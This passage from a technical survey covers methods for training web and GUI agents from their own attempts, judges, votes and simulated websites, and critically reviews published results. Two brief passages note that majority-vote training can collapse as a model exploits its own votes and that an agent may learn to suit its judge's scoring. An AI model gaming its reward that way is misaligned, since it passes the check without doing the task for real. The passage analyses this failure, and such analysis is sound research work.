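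The exercise can also run in reverse, with the model seeing two screenshots and working out which action led from the first to the second. The recording already contains the answer, so nobody has to write an instruction or judge the result. *UIShift* (Gao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 2,000 pairs of phone screenshots. A click earned the reward if it landed anywhere on the correct button.

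The model followed instructions better after this training, even though the training included none. Given a task and a screenshot from AndroidControl, a collection of human demonstrations on phones, it chose the recorded next action 55.2% of the time, up from 37.2%. Models trained on far more labelled data reached over 70%. The training pairs also came from AndroidControl, which took a year of paid work to record, so the experiment still relied on human recordings. Gao and colleagues suggest that automatic exploration could supply the pairs instead.

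*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) uses the same idea on a larger scale, with 1.85 million transitions from phones and websites. Its model learns to predict the next screen and to recover the action. Most of a screen stays the same after a click, so training gives extra weight to the parts that changed.

### Rewarding guesses that agree

Work on short-answer questions turned agreement between a model's answers into a reward. *TTRL* (2025) has a model answer the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it. Clicks need a looser matching rule, because two attempts can click the same button at different coordinates.

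Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, count votes for each point on the screen. Their method, GUI-RCPO, asks the model 16 times where a button is. Each answer is a box, or a single point that software expands into a small square, and it casts one vote for every pixel inside it. If $v_{x,y}$ is the number of votes for a pixel and $v_{\max}$ is the highest number anywhere, a guess covering the region $r_k$ earns

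$$R_k = \frac{1}{|r_k|\, v_{\max}} \sum_{(x,y)\in r_k} v_{x,y},$$

where $|r_k|$ is the number of pixels in the region.

Suppose the model guesses four times where the "Add to cart" button is on our cable's page. It draws the same box around the button three times and a box around "Add to wishlist" once. The highest count is 3, so the first three guesses each get a reward of 3/3 = 1 and the fourth gets 1/3. If the model had picked the wishlist button three times instead, those guesses would each have got 1 and the only correct guess 1/3.

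Du and colleagues trained three models on the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, without using its answers. They describe the average gain as 4–5%. This matches the results for the two general-purpose Qwen models, which improved by an average of 4.3 percentage points over three tests. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had already been trained to use interfaces, gained less than one point on each test, so the average for all three models is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models also improved on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test with high-resolution screenshots of professional software, which was not used in training.

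The method can correct a model whose predictions are imprecise or split between a few buttons. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help much if the model can't recognize the target at all.

### Learning from guesses that are probably wrong

*Learning from Reliable Negatives* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with the model's confidence. A model writes a click as text and nearly always assigns high probability to the formatting around the coordinates, so the method measures confidence only from the probabilities of the coordinate numbers. It takes the guess with the highest confidence out of 16 as a reference point. In the version called Confidence-Anchored Learning (CAL), guesses close to that point get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

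If the reference point is on the wrong button, CAL rewards the guesses around it. Guesses far from the reference point are still usually wrong, because a button covers only a small part of the screen. The second version, Confidence-Anchored Negative Learning (CANL), therefore ignores the nearby guesses and trains the model only to avoid the distant ones. On high-resolution screens, more than 95% of the guesses it penalised were wrong.

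The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent. The two research groups measured different starting scores for it.

| Training | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured by Du and colleagues | 86.5 | 19.8 |
| GUI-RCPO | 88.9 | 25.9 |
| None, measured by Liu and colleagues | 88.1 | 24.9 |
| CAL | 92.1 | 32.7 |
| CANL | 92.1 | 33.8 |

Liu and colleagues call the comparison with GUI-RCPO fair because both methods train on test screenshots. That is true for ScreenSpot-v2, but only CAL and CANL trained on ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots. CANL has a small advantage over CAL on ScreenSpot-Pro and none on ScreenSpot-v2, the easier test.

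A test with a 3-billion-parameter model supports the concern about rewarding wrong guesses. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on the guesses near the reference point, its ScreenSpot-v2 score peaked at 87.2% and then fell to 86.7%, while CAL reached 88.9%. With a reward that rose continuously as guesses got closer to the reference point, the score fell from 87.7% to 85.2% during training, probably because the model learned to copy the reference point's errors more exactly.

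### Using the elements a page marks as clickable

*GUICrafter* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its training signal from the page's code. Software lists in advance which elements on a saved page a user can click, type in or select from. The model then receives a very general instruction, such as to click any clickable area. The page doesn't respond to anything during training, although the paper describes the signal as feedback from interaction.

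Clickable elements can fill much of a page, so a simple hit-or-miss reward would be too easy to earn. The reward instead depends on how close the click $(x, y)$ is to the centre $(x_0, y_0)$ of the nearest suitable element:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-x_0)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-y_0)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right).$$

The values $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ grow with the element's width and height. A click on the exact centre earns 1.

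After training on 20,000 of these automatic examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right element in 39.7% of Mind2Web steps, up from 27.3%. Further training on 6,795 human-labelled steps raised this to 60.2%, which is 3.8 points higher than the 56.4% reached by training on the human-labelled steps alone.

The first stage teaches the model what a button looks like but not which button a task requires. On our cable's page, "Add to wishlist" would earn the same reward as "Add to cart". Fan and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the first stage's general instructions with human-written tasks. After that stage, the model got 51.9% of steps right on long Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.4% with the general instructions. After the second stage, the two versions were almost equal, at 52.1% and 51.3%, because the human labels in that stage also teach the model which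 button a task requires.

### Why agreement is weaker for whole tasks

More accurate clicking helps agents complete whole tasks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o plan 116 phone tasks while a small Qwen model located the buttons. Training the Qwen model with CAL raised successes from 29 to 35. But the reward trained that model only to click in the right place, and GPT-4o still planned what to do.

Rewarding agreement about the outcome of a whole task is riskier than rewarding agreement about where a button is. When a model locates a button, its guesses are often roughly right and the wrong ones are scattered, so the largest cluster is usually in the right place. In a long task, only a few attempts may get every step right. The correct result can still win a vote if the failures all end differently, but web agents often fail in the same way, so a wrong result can win instead.

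Suppose an agent attempts the cable task 16 times. In 11 attempts it overlooks the preset colour and puts a black cable in the cart, in three it buys the correct white cable, and in two it gets lost. A vote on the final cart would reward the 11 attempts that chose black and penalise the three correct ones. Training would then make the agent choose the black cable more often, so the next vote would favour it by a wider margin.

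Shared errors also persist when the task is only to find a button. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the wrong reference points stayed far from their targets throughout training, while the model became more confident in them. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to majority votes in general. They cite earlier research in which training on majority votes helped at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own votes. They consider evidence from outside the model, such as a program's test results, stronger because it doesn't depend on the model's existing predictions.

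Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested majority voting on complete web tasks, though they used it to choose actions and not to train the agent. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, another model grouped the equivalent ones, and the most popular action won. The success rates were:

| Actions proposed per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
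|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on WebArena-Lite before the gains levelled off, and it used about ten times as much compute. On Online-Mind2Web, where the attempts are longer, the agent lost about 22 of its 68 successes with 20 votes per step, although this was a single run. Lee and colleagues think the votes were probably split between equivalent actions that were worded differently. Better grouping might fix part of this problem, which is different from a shared error.

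The votes were more useful for finding doubtful steps. Successful attempts tended to have more agreement than failed ones. Lee and colleagues therefore followed the majority when it was clear and asked a model to choose only when the votes were divided. With the best settings, this raised the success rate to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Having the model choose at every step worked less well, partly because it sometimes overruled a large majority that was right.

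## Learning from the agent's own scored attempts

Once a checker, judge or vote has scored the agent's attempts, a developer can use the scores to train the model. The simplest way is to train it to imitate its own successful attempts. More demanding methods also use the failures, or keep collecting new attempts as the model improves. If the score is only pass or fail, the model can't learn much with any of these methods from a task it fails every time, so a lot of the research is about finding tasks it can sometimes do.

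### An early experiment on WebArena

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could improve without a teacher or a checker. Qwen-1.5-72B attempted all 812 WebArena tasks once and completed 58 of them (7.1%). That is not far above the 4.7% an agent gets by answering "N/A" to every task, which is correct for tasks that can't be done.

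To choose training data, the researchers dropped every attempt in which the model said it couldn't continue, gave no real answer or caused an error. Of the 58 attempts that remained, 25 had succeeded. The filter raised the share of successes from 7% to 43% without anyone checking the attempts.

Training on steps from these attempts raised the number of tasks the model solved from 58 to 72. Patel and colleagues also had the model invent examples for other websites, including the task, the page and the next action. Adding those examples raised the number to 76 (9.4%), but training on them alone lowered it to 50. They also sorted the tasks into 136 kinds and found that the version that solved 72 tasks had gained the ability to solve nine kinds and lost the ability to solve four.

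A second round went less well. The filter kept 131 attempts, partly because the researchers used the original model's attempt when they rejected the new one. Only 33 of the 131 had succeeded, so the share of successes fell from 43% to 25%. The model trained on them solved 68 tasks, four fewer than after the first round. That difference could be chance, but the drop in data quality is large. One likely cause is that the filter looked for signs of giving up, which the model rarely showed after the first round trained it only on attempts without them.

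### Imitating only the successes

Most later work replaces that filter with a judge or a checker and keeps the rest of the procedure, which is rejection fine-tuning. Suppose the agent makes $N$ attempts at each task $g$. Let $r(\tau)$ be 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $h_t$ stand for everything the agent had seen and done before action $a_t$, including the instruction. Training then maximises

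$$\sum_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_{g,i}) \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The inner sum is ordinary imitation, which makes each recorded action more likely. The factor $r$ removes failed attempts. If all $N$ attempts at a task fail, every term for that task is zero, so the task has no effect on the trained model.

The same factor explains why filtering fills the data with easy tasks, as it did with InSTA's lookups.

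Making more attempts has limited benefit because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent attempted WebArena tasks eight times each. It succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts, averaged over four sites, and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once, so about a quarter had no successful attempt to imitate. Eight attempts would have solved almost all the tasks if they had been equally hard and every attempt independent.

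That agent stores memories of past attempts instead of changing its parameters, and it had a similar problem. The average gain was 23.0 points on tasks where it drew on memories of mostly successful attempts, and 13.0 points where it drew on mostly failed ones. Where all the earlier attempts had failed, the gain was only 3.3 points.

### Learning from pairs

Rejection fine-tuning throws away the failures, although a failure can show the model what to avoid. Preference training uses both. It takes a good action $a^+$ and a bad action $a^-$ that follow the same history $h$, and minimises

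$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

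In the cable task, two attempts might both search, filter and sort, but then one opens the black cable and the other opens the cable that comes in white. Suppose the model originally gave the black cable a probability of 60% and the white one 20%. If training changes these to 30% and 40%, the first logarithm, for the white cable, becomes 0.69 and the second, for the black cable, becomes −0.69. The bracket rises from 0 to 1.39, so the loss falls.

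*Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, Wang et al.) gets such pairs by comparing a successful attempt with a failed one and finding the first step where they differ. That step isn't always the mistake. If one attempt filters before sorting and the other sorts before filtering, the real error may come much later, and training would then penalise a harmless choice. The method also needs at least one success and one failure on the same task.

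*AutoWebGLM* (2024) uses preference training to correct errors the model made in its own sampled attempts. Because this training can be unstable, the paper adds an imitation term to the loss. The last stage is rejection fine-tuning.

### Online reinforcement learning

A fixed set of attempts goes out of date as the model learns, because it records the mistakes of an earlier version. Online reinforcement learning collects new attempts from the current model, updates it, and repeats. The oldest method, REINFORCE, changes the parameters in the direction

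$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau,g)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in parameters that most increases the probability of an action.

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so failed attempts have no effect. The method then amounts to rejection fine-tuning repeated on fresh data. The researchers expect that making the actions in failed attempts less likely would work better, but they left this out because training only on successes was more stable and made experiments faster.

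New attempts take a long time to collect because browsers are slow. With 128 processors and 24 H100 GPUs, one system collects 1,800 attempts of about 13 steps each in half an hour. At that rate, collecting 36,000 attempts takes ten hours, not counting training. A system that makes every browser wait for the slowest one takes four to five times as long.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Hu and colleagues identify group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as the main approach to online training for agents that use graphical interfaces. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

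$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage takes the place of $R$ in the update. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move the model.

Suppose the agent attempts the cable task eight times and buys the right cable twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every action in the two successes more likely and every action in the six failures less likely. Other results give:

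| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or failure in a group has a large effect on training. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. If attempts are independent and the agent succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of groups contain no success. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups contain no failure. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical outcomes. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model sometimes solves.

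The advantage still applies to a whole attempt, so the credit assignment problem remains.

Small models often fail too consistently to start by learning from their own attempts. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a system that first trains Qwen3-VL-4B to imitate a small set of attempts by a stronger open model, then trains it further by comparing groups of its own attempts on live websites. This agent, which WebHarbor's developers used for comparison, improved from 47.0% to 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web in the second stage. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested different starting points for reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards and concluded that the imitation stage was important. Training therefore often still includes demonstrations, even if a model produces them.

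*OpAgent* skipped that stage in its WebArena run, which started from a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Reinforcement learning may add abilities, or it may only make a model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. If it only added consistency, the trained model's lead over the original should shrink when both get several attempts. Here the lead grew, from 8.1 points with one attempt to 10.7 with five. But the score on map tasks rose from 8.2% to 42.3%, while scores on the other four sites rose by only 3.5 to 9.3 points. The original model may have had a particular problem with the map that training fixed.

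### Turning failures into new tasks

As the agent improves, it ends up either always solving or never solving each task in a fixed set. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) address this by training the agent in phases and generating new tasks during training. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), the system rewrites the instructions that the agent failed to carry out, making them simpler or more complicated. A critic model filters the rewritten instructions, and the agent attempts the remaining ones in the next phase.

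If an agent can't find the cheapest white cable with four stars, its next task might be to put any white cable in the cart. Once it can do that, later tasks can add back the rating and price requirements. A newly written task has no checker, so Qi and colleagues also train an outcome reward model to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

When the tasks change, each phase of training shifts the model towards the current tasks, and it can forget what it learned from earlier ones. The researchers call this problem policy distribution drift.

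WebRL removes the need to write every task by hand, but it still starts from tasks that people wrote. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that WebRL trained on the WebArena tasks outside WebArena-Lite, its test set, so the agent practised on the same sites it was tested on.

Later measurements of WebRL on WebArena-Lite differ. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 38.8% (64 of 165 tasks) for the published 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 version, while *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* lists WebRL at 46.1% (76 tasks). The two tests may have used different agent versions or settings, but the 12-task gap is larger than many of the improvements that papers report over WebRL.

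A related method uses the agent's failures to choose existing tasks instead of writing new ones. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro writes tasks in advance, and filtering leaves 1,573 feasible ones. After each phase, another model searches this pool for tasks similar to those the agent failed, so the tasks it selects have already been checked for feasibility. The system still generates variations on failed tasks in areas where the pool has few tasks, such as maps.

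### Separating the proposer, agent and evaluator

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses no human-written tasks. A proposer model generates tasks from the name of a well-known site, such as Amazon. For a less familiar site, it also gets screenshots from people's visits. The agent has up to ten steps to complete each task. An evaluator then reads the last three screenshots and the agent's answer and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent learns by imitating its successful attempts, including the reasoning it wrote before each action. The proposer and evaluator stay the same during training.

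Zhou and colleagues assume that inventing and checking tasks is easier for models than doing them. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as proposer and evaluator in some runs and the small Qwen2-VL-7B in others. The agent improved even when the model in those two roles was much worse than the agent, so the agent can't have learned only by copying a stronger model's knowledge.

Their agent, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, scored 33.0% on WebVoyager. They report that PAE brought a relative improvement of more than 30% on both new tasks and new websites. Without any training, the same model scores 0.9% in Yang and colleagues' tests, and the 7-billion-parameter version scores 0.0%. A method that imitates successes can't improve a model that never succeeds, so part of the increase to 33.0% probably comes from demonstrations. Yang and colleagues describe versions of these models that were first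 trained to imitate Claude 3 Sonnet's attempts at PAE's tasks.

PAE keeps proposing the same kinds of task however good the agent gets. SAGE, which Yang and colleagues built on PAE, adjusts the difficulty of tasks to the agent's performance. Before training, the agent explores each site and records what it finds. The task generator uses these records and the agent's recent results to propose new tasks. If the agent often fails to find an apple pie recipe that takes under 30 minutes and has more than four stars and 50 likes, the generator drops the star-rating condition. If the agent always succeeds, the generator adds a condition or joins two tasks together. Every batch includes some of the original tasks so that the agent doesn't forget how to do them.

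SAGE also searches during each attempt. From a given page it tries several actions, continues from the most promising one and records which branches end in success. The branches provide the pairs for preference training.

Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on tasks from WebArena. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
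| None | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| PAE | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| SAGE with a fixed set of tasks | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| SAGE without search or preference pairs | 25.2 | 36.9 |
| Full SAGE | 27.1 | 39.7 |

PAE's simpler loop accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total gain. Adjusting the tasks adds 4.2 points for the larger model, and search with preference pairs adds 2.8. The researchers removed search and pairs together, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of trying more actions from that of learning from the failures. On tasks that take people more than 15 steps, the larger agent succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 9% for PAE.

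The reward may also have helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. SAGE's evaluator is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained partly on a limited number of human labels. Its judgments matched people's on 90% of attempts, compared with 75% before this training and 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those labels are human supervision, although Yang and colleagues call the framework "supervision-free".

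### Many easy tasks or fewer hard ones

WebGym tests the choice of tasks on a much larger scale. Bai and colleagues combined ten existing collections into a training set of 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. Most of the tasks come from InSTA and PAE. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, and a task's difficulty is the number of facts in its rubric.

The rubric can also be used to derive easier tasks from hard ones. One original task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, along with details of the pianist and the event. Its nine facts fall into three groups: whether the concert qualifies, who the pianist is, and when and where the concert takes place. Using only some of the groups produces five easier tasks with three to seven facts each. These are possible whenever the original is, while a simpler task that a model invents from scratch may not be.

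The reward comes from a GPT-4o judge that requires every item in the rubric, except where a collection supplies a reference answer. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on 1,167 tasks, each on a different website that was absent from training. The best success rate in each run, in per cent, was:

| Training tasks, easy : medium : hard | Step limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 26.2 |
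| 2 : 5 : 3, about half of the subject areas removed | 15, 30, 45 | 31.0 |
| 2 : 5 : 3 | 15, 30, 45 | 34.5 |
| Medium only | 15, 30, 45 | 35.0 |
| Easy only | 15, 30, 45 | 36.9 |
| 25 : 5 : 1, a random sample | 15, 30, 45 | 38.2 |
| 25 : 5 : 1, a random sample | 10, 20, 30 | 42.9 |

Removing half of the subject areas lowered performance by 3.5 points, although the agent made a similar number of attempts and still had about 150,000 tasks to choose from. The gain therefore came from the variety of tasks rather than from more sampling.

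A less expected result is that training on easy tasks alone worked better than training on a mix that favoured harder ones. Bai and colleagues point out that about 80% of WebGym's tasks are easy and that these cover far more websites than the harder ones. An agent that trains mainly on hard tasks sees the same tasks repeatedly. Adding a few harder tasks to the easy ones raised the score by another 1.3 points, or about 15 test tasks, which could be due to chance.

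Cutting the step limits by a third raised the score by nearly five points, the largest single improvement. With a shorter limit, the slowest successful attempts count as failures, so the agent no longer learns their unnecessary steps. The researchers applied the same idea to single steps by dropping any action that left the screen unchanged, even in a successful attempt. Without that rule, the run in the third row reached 33.0% instead of 34.5%.

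Writing notes to itself at each step also helped the agent after training. It needs these notes to compare products on different pages. Before training, the notes slightly lowered its score, from 27.4% to 26.2%. After training, the agent with notes scored 34.5% and the one without them scored 31.5%.

These figures somewhat overstate performance, since each is the highest score a run reached on the test tasks, and most settings had only one run. Like Yang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues measured how well their judge agreed with people but didn't train a second agent with a worse judge, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the rubric. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on 300 of the same tasks, but it used a prompt written for Qwen and older-style screenshots with numbered buttons, so the result doesn't mean that the small model is the better web agent in general.

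### When more rounds stop helping

Performance in WebGym's run on mostly hard tasks began to decline after about 36,000 attempts. By then the agent had repeated many of the same tasks, and Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. It didn't appear when they trained only on easy tasks, which suggests that a larger supply of tasks can postpone it. More tasks wouldn't have fixed the separate problem in Patel and colleagues' second round, where the filter let through the agent's own failures.

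OpAgent reports a gain from adding the best attempts from reinforcement learning to its imitation data and training again. On 87 live websites, the average WebJudge score rose from 3.09 to 3.56 out of 5, compared with 2.01 for the original model. However, the run that scored 3.09 used no imitation training, so the difference also includes the effect of ordinary imitation data. WebJudge also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the agent learning to suit WebJudge's scoring.

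Fixing old failures is also easier than improving on new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested agents that keep written lessons from past attempts instead of changing their parameters. On four WebArena-Verified sites, the agents recovered 3.5% to 15.4% of their earlier failures, but most finished no better on new tasks than they started. One Qwen model recovered 11.1% of its practice tasks on the Reddit site, while its success on new ones fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. WebGym's results on unfamiliar websites suggest that training the parameters may generalise better, but a higher score on practice tasks isn't enough to show that an agent has generalised.

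Live websites can also block the agent during long training runs. The supplementary material for *WebGym* shows that this happened increasingly often as training went on. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect blocked pages, and their system stopped sending the agent to those sites.

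## Practising in a simulated web

A world model is a language model trained to predict the next page from the current page and an action, so an agent can practise on it instead of a real website. When the agent clicks, the world model generates the next page, and the agent continues from that page. Agents have improved on real benchmarks after practising this way, but the simulation is most reliable over a few steps, and agents still need real data as well.

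### What the simulator predicts

Given a page $o_t$ and an action $a_t$, the world model produces a predicted page

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t),$$

where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The agent's next action applies to that predicted page, so from the second step on the world model works from its own output. The pages are usually text, most often accessibility trees. If the agent clicks "Add to cart" in our cable task, the world model might return the same product page with a confirmation message and a cart counter that has gone from 0 to 1.

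A world model can be trained on recordings of real browsing, which nobody has to label. Even a random click is useful because it shows what a button does. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 1.06 million trajectories, many of them from software that clicked at random on ordinary websites. They then had agents practise inside the model and kept 8,000 of the resulting trajectories. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's WebArena score from 9.8% to 20.7%.

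Simulated practice avoids the slow pages and blocked visits of the live web. When Xiao and colleagues first checked whether the sites on their initial list of web addresses were reachable, only 15.7% of the addresses passed. Mistakes are also harmless, since an agent that buys the wrong cable in a simulated shop spends no money. However, a world model can only learn about recorded pages. If the recording agents had to stop before logging in or paying, the simulated checkout is largely guesswork.

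### DynaWeb

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, used a world model for online reinforcement learning. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent from NNetNav and trained a much larger model, GPT-oss-120b, on NNetNav's recordings to act as the web. This model learns to describe only what changes after an action, then applies the description to the old page. Training works as follows:

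1. Software picks a page from a recorded attempt, either the first page or a later one, along with the task.
2. The agent writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
3. The world model predicts the next page.
4. The agent and world model repeat this for up to five steps, or until the world model produces a final page.
5. A model reads the imagined attempt and gives it 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if not.
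6. Software replaces half of the imagined attempts, chosen at random, with real ones from NNetNav's dataset.
7. The agent's parameters change to favour the attempts with higher rewards.

The last step uses a relative of GRPO called group sequence policy optimisation. It measures how much the update has changed the probability of a whole attempt:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid g, o_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid g, o_1)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

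Here $y$ is everything the agent wrote during the attempt, $|y|$ is its length and $o_1$ is the starting page. Training raises $s$ for attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, within a fixed limit.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five WebArena sites and 13 WebVoyager sites:

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8 | 28.5 |
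| World model used only to look ahead before acting | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| WebRL | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| DynaWeb with an untrained world model | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| DynaWeb | 31.0 | 35.4 |

The two DynaWeb rows provide the best evidence that the simulator matters. Both agents trained with the same method, but the one with the trained world model scored 10 points higher on WebArena. On WebVoyager, practising with the untrained world model brought no gain. DynaWeb's improvement on WebVoyager is less certain, because Murty and colleagues had reported 35.2% for the starting agent, almost exactly what DynaWeb reached.

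Ding and colleagues also varied the share of real attempts. Practising only in the simulator left the agent worse than the starting agent. With about 40% real attempts it did much better than the starting agent, and adding more helped less and less. The real attempts, which Ding and colleagues call "expert trajectories", are NNetNav's machine-made demonstrations, and the starting agent had already learned to imitate them. They probably help more by keeping the agent close to behaviour that works on real pages than by teaching it anything new.

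### Searching for demonstrations

A simulated website lets an agent return to any earlier page and try something else, even after an action that would be irreversible on a real site. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to search for good demonstrations. Its world model, which simulates the website, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on WebArena pages.

The search builds a tree of actions and predicted pages. At each point it tries at least three actions, the world model predicts where each leads, and GPT-4 scores the result. To decide which branch $C$ to explore next, the search computes

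$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}},$$

where $v_C$ is the branch's average score, $n_C$ is how often the search has visited it, $n_P$ is the number of visits to the page before it, and $\epsilon$ sets how much to favour neglected branches. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and the search has visited the results page for our cable ten times. A branch with a score of 0.7 and eight visits gets 1.24, while one with a score of 0.5 and two visits gets 1.57. The search therefore tries the second branch, although it looks worse so far.

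High-scoring paths become demonstrations, and GPT-4 turns the failed branches beside them into examples of recovering from a mistake. In the cable task, the agent might open the page for a cable that comes only in black, note the problem, go back and open the right one. An agent trained on the successful paths alone completed 8 of 134 WebArena-Lite tasks, and adding the recovery examples raised this to 13.

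Gao and colleagues also gave the agent a warm-up of about 15,000 exercises in describing pages, explaining buttons and predicting changes. They tried the same warm-up with two older datasets. The number of tasks solved out of 134 was:

| Training trajectories | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek, 20,000 from tutorials | 13 | 16 |
| OS-Genesis, 7,400 from real WebArena sites | 15 | 20 |
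| WebSynthesis, about 4,000 simulated | 13 | 20 |

The paper's claim that simulated data outperforms real data is based on comparing WebSynthesis after the warm-up with OS-Genesis without it. When both get the warm-up, they perform equally well. This is still a good result for simulated data because WebSynthesis used about half as many trajectories, but the warm-up exercises came from exploring the real WebArena sites.

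### Simulators that adjust the difficulty

In *GenEnv*, the simulator writes tasks instead of pages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train it alongside the agent and reward it for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. If the agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of a batch, the simulator earns

$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. With $\beta = 10$, a batch that the agent solves half the time earns 1, and one it solves 90% of the time earns 0.20. The target is one half because the training signal from a task with success probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.5.

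In GenEnv, the agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks rose from 13.8% and settled between about 40% and 60%, while the tasks came to require longer answers. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. On a test of calling software functions, the agent scored 45.8%, compared with 43.8% for one trained on a fixed set of about three times as many examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the five benchmarks involves navigating websites, so GenEnv's results support adjusting the difficulty of tasks but aren't evidence that a model can simulate the web.

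*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate web pages. The model is trained to reason about an agent's action, then predict the next page and the reward. The pages it writes list only the useful elements. Before each prediction, software retrieves similar steps from past attempts for the model to use as examples. The model also writes harder versions of tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

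The table shows the range of success rates for three small agents trained with GRPO:

| Where the agent practised | Real steps | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 62.1–66.1% | 6.1–7.3% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 59.3–68.3% | 9.1–13.3% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.5–75.0% | 9.7–13.9% |

On WebShop, simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps worked better than 80,000 steps of real practice. The zero in the table leaves out the real steps used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested between 2,000 and 20,000 of those, so the total was at most 25,000 real steps, less than a third of 80,000.

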